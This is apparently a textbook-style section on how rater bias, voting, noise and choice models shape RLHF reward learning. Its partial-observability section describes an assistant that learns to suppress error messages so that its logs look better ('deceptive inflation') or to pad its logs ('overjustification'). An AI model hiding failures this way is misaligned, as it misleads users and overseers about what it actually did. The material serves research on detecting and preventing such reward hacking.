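Policy training can magnify even a small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which studies errors caused by an evaluator's condition while judging, describes a bias that moves a choice from 50% to 53%. This adds only 0.12 to the fitted gap, but training with a KL weight of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3. At the same weight, the length bonus of 0.5 would multiply the odds of a long answer by 148.

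According to Lambert, common biases in preference data include favouring long answers, certain kinds of formatting, good openings, and answers that flatter evaluators or agree with their stated beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the last of these, setting aside sampling noise and limits on the reward model. If evaluators favour answers that affirm the user's view, the learned reward favours agreement even when the user is wrong.

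Length and formatting are easier to correct than flattery because an engineer can measure them. The engineer can add a term for length to the comparison model, fit it along with the reward, and leave it out when training the policy. But the engineer cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether a longer answer won because evaluators are biased towards length or because it contains more useful detail. The engineer has to either decide that length should not count or obtain better judgements of some of the same pairs. If experts choose the long answer 43% of the time and ordinary evaluators 55%, the difference in log-odds recovers the bonus of 0.5, provided the experts are unbiased and as noisy as the ordinary evaluators. For fluent but false answers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

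### Why repeated votes may not help

A majority vote removes only the errors that vary from one vote to the next. If the errors in any two votes on the same pair have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten votes are worth 3.6 and 100 votes are worth 4.8, and no number of votes is worth more than five.

Asking the same person again mostly corrects momentary slips. Someone who overlooks an arithmetic error today will probably overlook it tomorrow. Other people may notice it, so a panel reduces the effect of individual blind spots, but not shared ones. If most people miss the error and prefer the flawed answer, more votes make the wrong result more likely, as they did when the majority preferred the worse policy. This limits every method that relies on votes to cancel mistakes, including ZPG and Sign-SZPO.

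*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistencies in judgements vary systematically with prompt framing and content type, so pooling more judgements may not remove them. A richer noise model, with separate parameters for each evaluator or each item, could in principle account for these patterns. Fitting one requires engineers to record who made each judgement and under what conditions, and to have people judge some pairs more than once. The paper does not establish how much of this checking would noticeably improve the data.

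### Rewards collected or decisions made

An evaluator can also judge accurately but by a different standard from the one the model assumes. When people compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments, the usual model assumes that they go by the partial return, the sum of rewards collected within the segment:

partial return = Σ r_t

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people go by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results,

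regret = V\*(start) − (Σ r_t + V\*(end))

where V\* is the highest total reward obtainable from a given situation onwards. Both models put the difference between two segments through the logistic curve, and under the regret model the segment with less regret is more likely to win.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination. Each step gives a reward of -1 and arriving gives a reward of 50, so V\* is 50 minus the number of steps remaining, or 45 at the start. In one segment the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away and picks up a coin worth 1.

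| Segment | Partial return | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps closer | −2 | 47 | 0 |
| Two steps further away, with the coin | −1 | 43 | 3 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose the second segment 73% of the time, whereas the regret model predicts that they will choose the first segment 95% of the time.

For actions with random results, Knox and colleagues use a more general formula:

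regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

Here Q\* is the expected total from taking action a_t in situation s_t and acting optimally afterwards. Using an expectation removes luck from the judgement. If a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand, buying it has a regret of 0.9 whether or not it wins. Under partial return, buying a winning ticket looks like an excellent decision.

If people do follow the regret model, their choices provide more information. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments then determine which policies are optimal, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments contain every optimal action and no others.

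Partial return lacks this guarantee. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so choices between them stay the same. But it changes the van's reward per step from -1 to 1, and the best policy is then to drive around forever. Error-free choices can also fail to determine the best policy. Suppose a gamble wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise, and refusing it yields 0. An evaluator who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10.

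Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rewards in a delivery game. The regret model fitted better, with an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was about 57% for regret, 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing.

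When the training sets were small, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned under the partial-return model. With the largest sets, both models always succeeded. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which did worse than acting at random when trained without that batch.

In simulations on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with or without noise. Each model learned from choices it had generated. The result therefore shows how informative such choices would be if people followed the model exactly, but it doesn't show whether they do.

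Using regret requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, because V\* depends on everything that could happen after the segment ends. It also requires a new V\* for every candidate reward, which Knox and colleagues approximate from a stored set of policies. Evaluators must also be able to recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks. The two models are equivalent when both segments begin in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Complete answers to a single prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between them matters mainly for robots and for language models that work over many steps.

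### Teaching people to follow the model

Instead of changing the model to fit people, engineers can try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards partial return or regret. Everyone first learned the rewards of the delivery game. The experiments used several methods:

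- Showing figures: the screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it.
- Training: people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. The question also named that quantity.
- Training on another task: people learned the calculation in the delivery game but then judged a space game with different rewards.
- Rewording: the question "Which path do you prefer?" became one about "better immediate outcomes" for partial return, or "better decision-making" for regret.

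The table shows the share of choices that agreed with an error-free version of each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing figures | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training on another task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
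| Rewording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every experiment, the control group already agreed more with regret than with partial return. This supports Knox and colleagues' account, and it also left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in partial return.

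The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the smaller experiments' results. They treat each choice as independent, but ten people supplied about 500 choices per group, and one person's choices tend to resemble one another. The researchers also replaced many participants who failed attention or comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment.

People trained to follow partial return did so much more consistently, but the rewards learned from their choices often led to poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question worded to make people credit lucky outcomes instead moved their choices towards regret, which does not count luck.

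Showing people the figures requires knowing the true reward, so it cannot solve the problem in practice. Training people requires a practice task with a known reward. Rewording the question requires neither, but its effect was small and appeared only for partial return.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour

An evaluator with the right standard can still make mistakes because they lack information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that an evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares expected utilities under that belief. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the evaluator.

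One of their examples involves an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The following utilities are illustrative:

| What happened | What the log shows | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 4 |
| Assistant did not try | Nothing | 0 |
| Installation failed, error visible | Error message | −2 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −4 |

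The hidden failure is worse because the user does not know anything needs fixing. An evaluator who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the assistant hid an error or never tried. If the evaluator puts a 10% chance on a hidden error, the empty log has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−4), or −0.4. The evaluator therefore prefers the empty log to the visible error in 83% of comparisons, although an evaluator who knew about the hidden error would prefer the visible one 88% of the time.

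If installation succeeds half the time, a policy of reporting errors has a true average utility of 1, and a policy of hiding them has 0. But the evaluator values the policy of hiding errors at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.4), or 1.8. Training on these comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors, and more comparisons only reinforce this behavior. The incentive disappears once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden error above 50%.

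But a suspicious evaluator can cause a different failure. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation.

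They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever each outcome always produces the same observation and training settles on a policy that looks best but is not. The argument rests on an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than a truly optimal policy that does not look best. Either the overestimate has grown, which is called deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk, which is called overjustification. The same result applies to DPO, because it fits its implicit reward to the same judgements.

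If engineers know what evaluators believe when they see each observation, they can build those beliefs into the comparison model. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four settings. Training that accounted for the beliefs found the best policy in three settings, compared with none for ordinary training, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

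Even if we know the evaluator's beliefs, we may not be able to determine the utility. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so we can learn only the average utility of those two cases from comparisons. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a utility of 4 for each fits the comparisons as well as −96 for success with errors visible and 104 for success with errors suppressed, but a policy trained on the second pair would suppress errors.

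Other remedies give evaluators more information. They could inspect a sample of cases in full, which takes more work, or ask the AI system about what it did. Asking works only if the system answers reliably, which Lang and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

### Comparisons as preferences over distributions of text

The methods so far treat a utility as something to increase. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suggest that an evaluator may instead have in mind an ideal distribution of texts, p\*, and choose between two texts according to their probabilities under it:

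P(a preferred to b) = p\*(a) / (p\*(a) + p\*(b))

This is Luce's formula, with the strength of each text equal to how often it should appear. The utility is then log p\*, and a fitted reward model estimates it up to a constant. If answers A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, the ideal policy produces them 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. Always answering A would maximise the reward but not match what the evaluator wants.

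The right policy therefore depends on what evaluators mean by their choices. In the earlier example with a reference policy that favoured C, DPO raised A only from 10% to 20% and left C at 44%. This result is wrong if evaluators choose according to p\*, because DPO multiplies p\* by the reference probabilities, but it is right if they judge only how much more often each answer should appear than it does now. Both accounts predict the same choices, so we cannot tell which is true from comparisons alone, however many we collect.

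The simple version of this account works poorly when the texts being compared differ in length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a particular long text is usually much less probable than a particular short one, even for a writer who almost always writes at length. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated evaluator. Under the formula above, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time. When they adjusted the probabilities for length in tokens, the figure fell to 5%.

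Wrong assumptions about who is judging can be just as damaging. In a simulation with one evaluator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, a model that assumed a single evaluator learned to serve lukewarm coffee. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes without knowing who had made each choice. The same approach failed on language models. When some evaluators liked short sentences and others liked long ones, the model produced many medium-length sentences.

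Labels showing who made each choice would help when evaluators have different tastes, but they would not show whether an evaluator wants the best answer every time or a particular mix of answers. To learn that, engineers would have to ask evaluators for something other than a comparison, such as how often each answer should appear.
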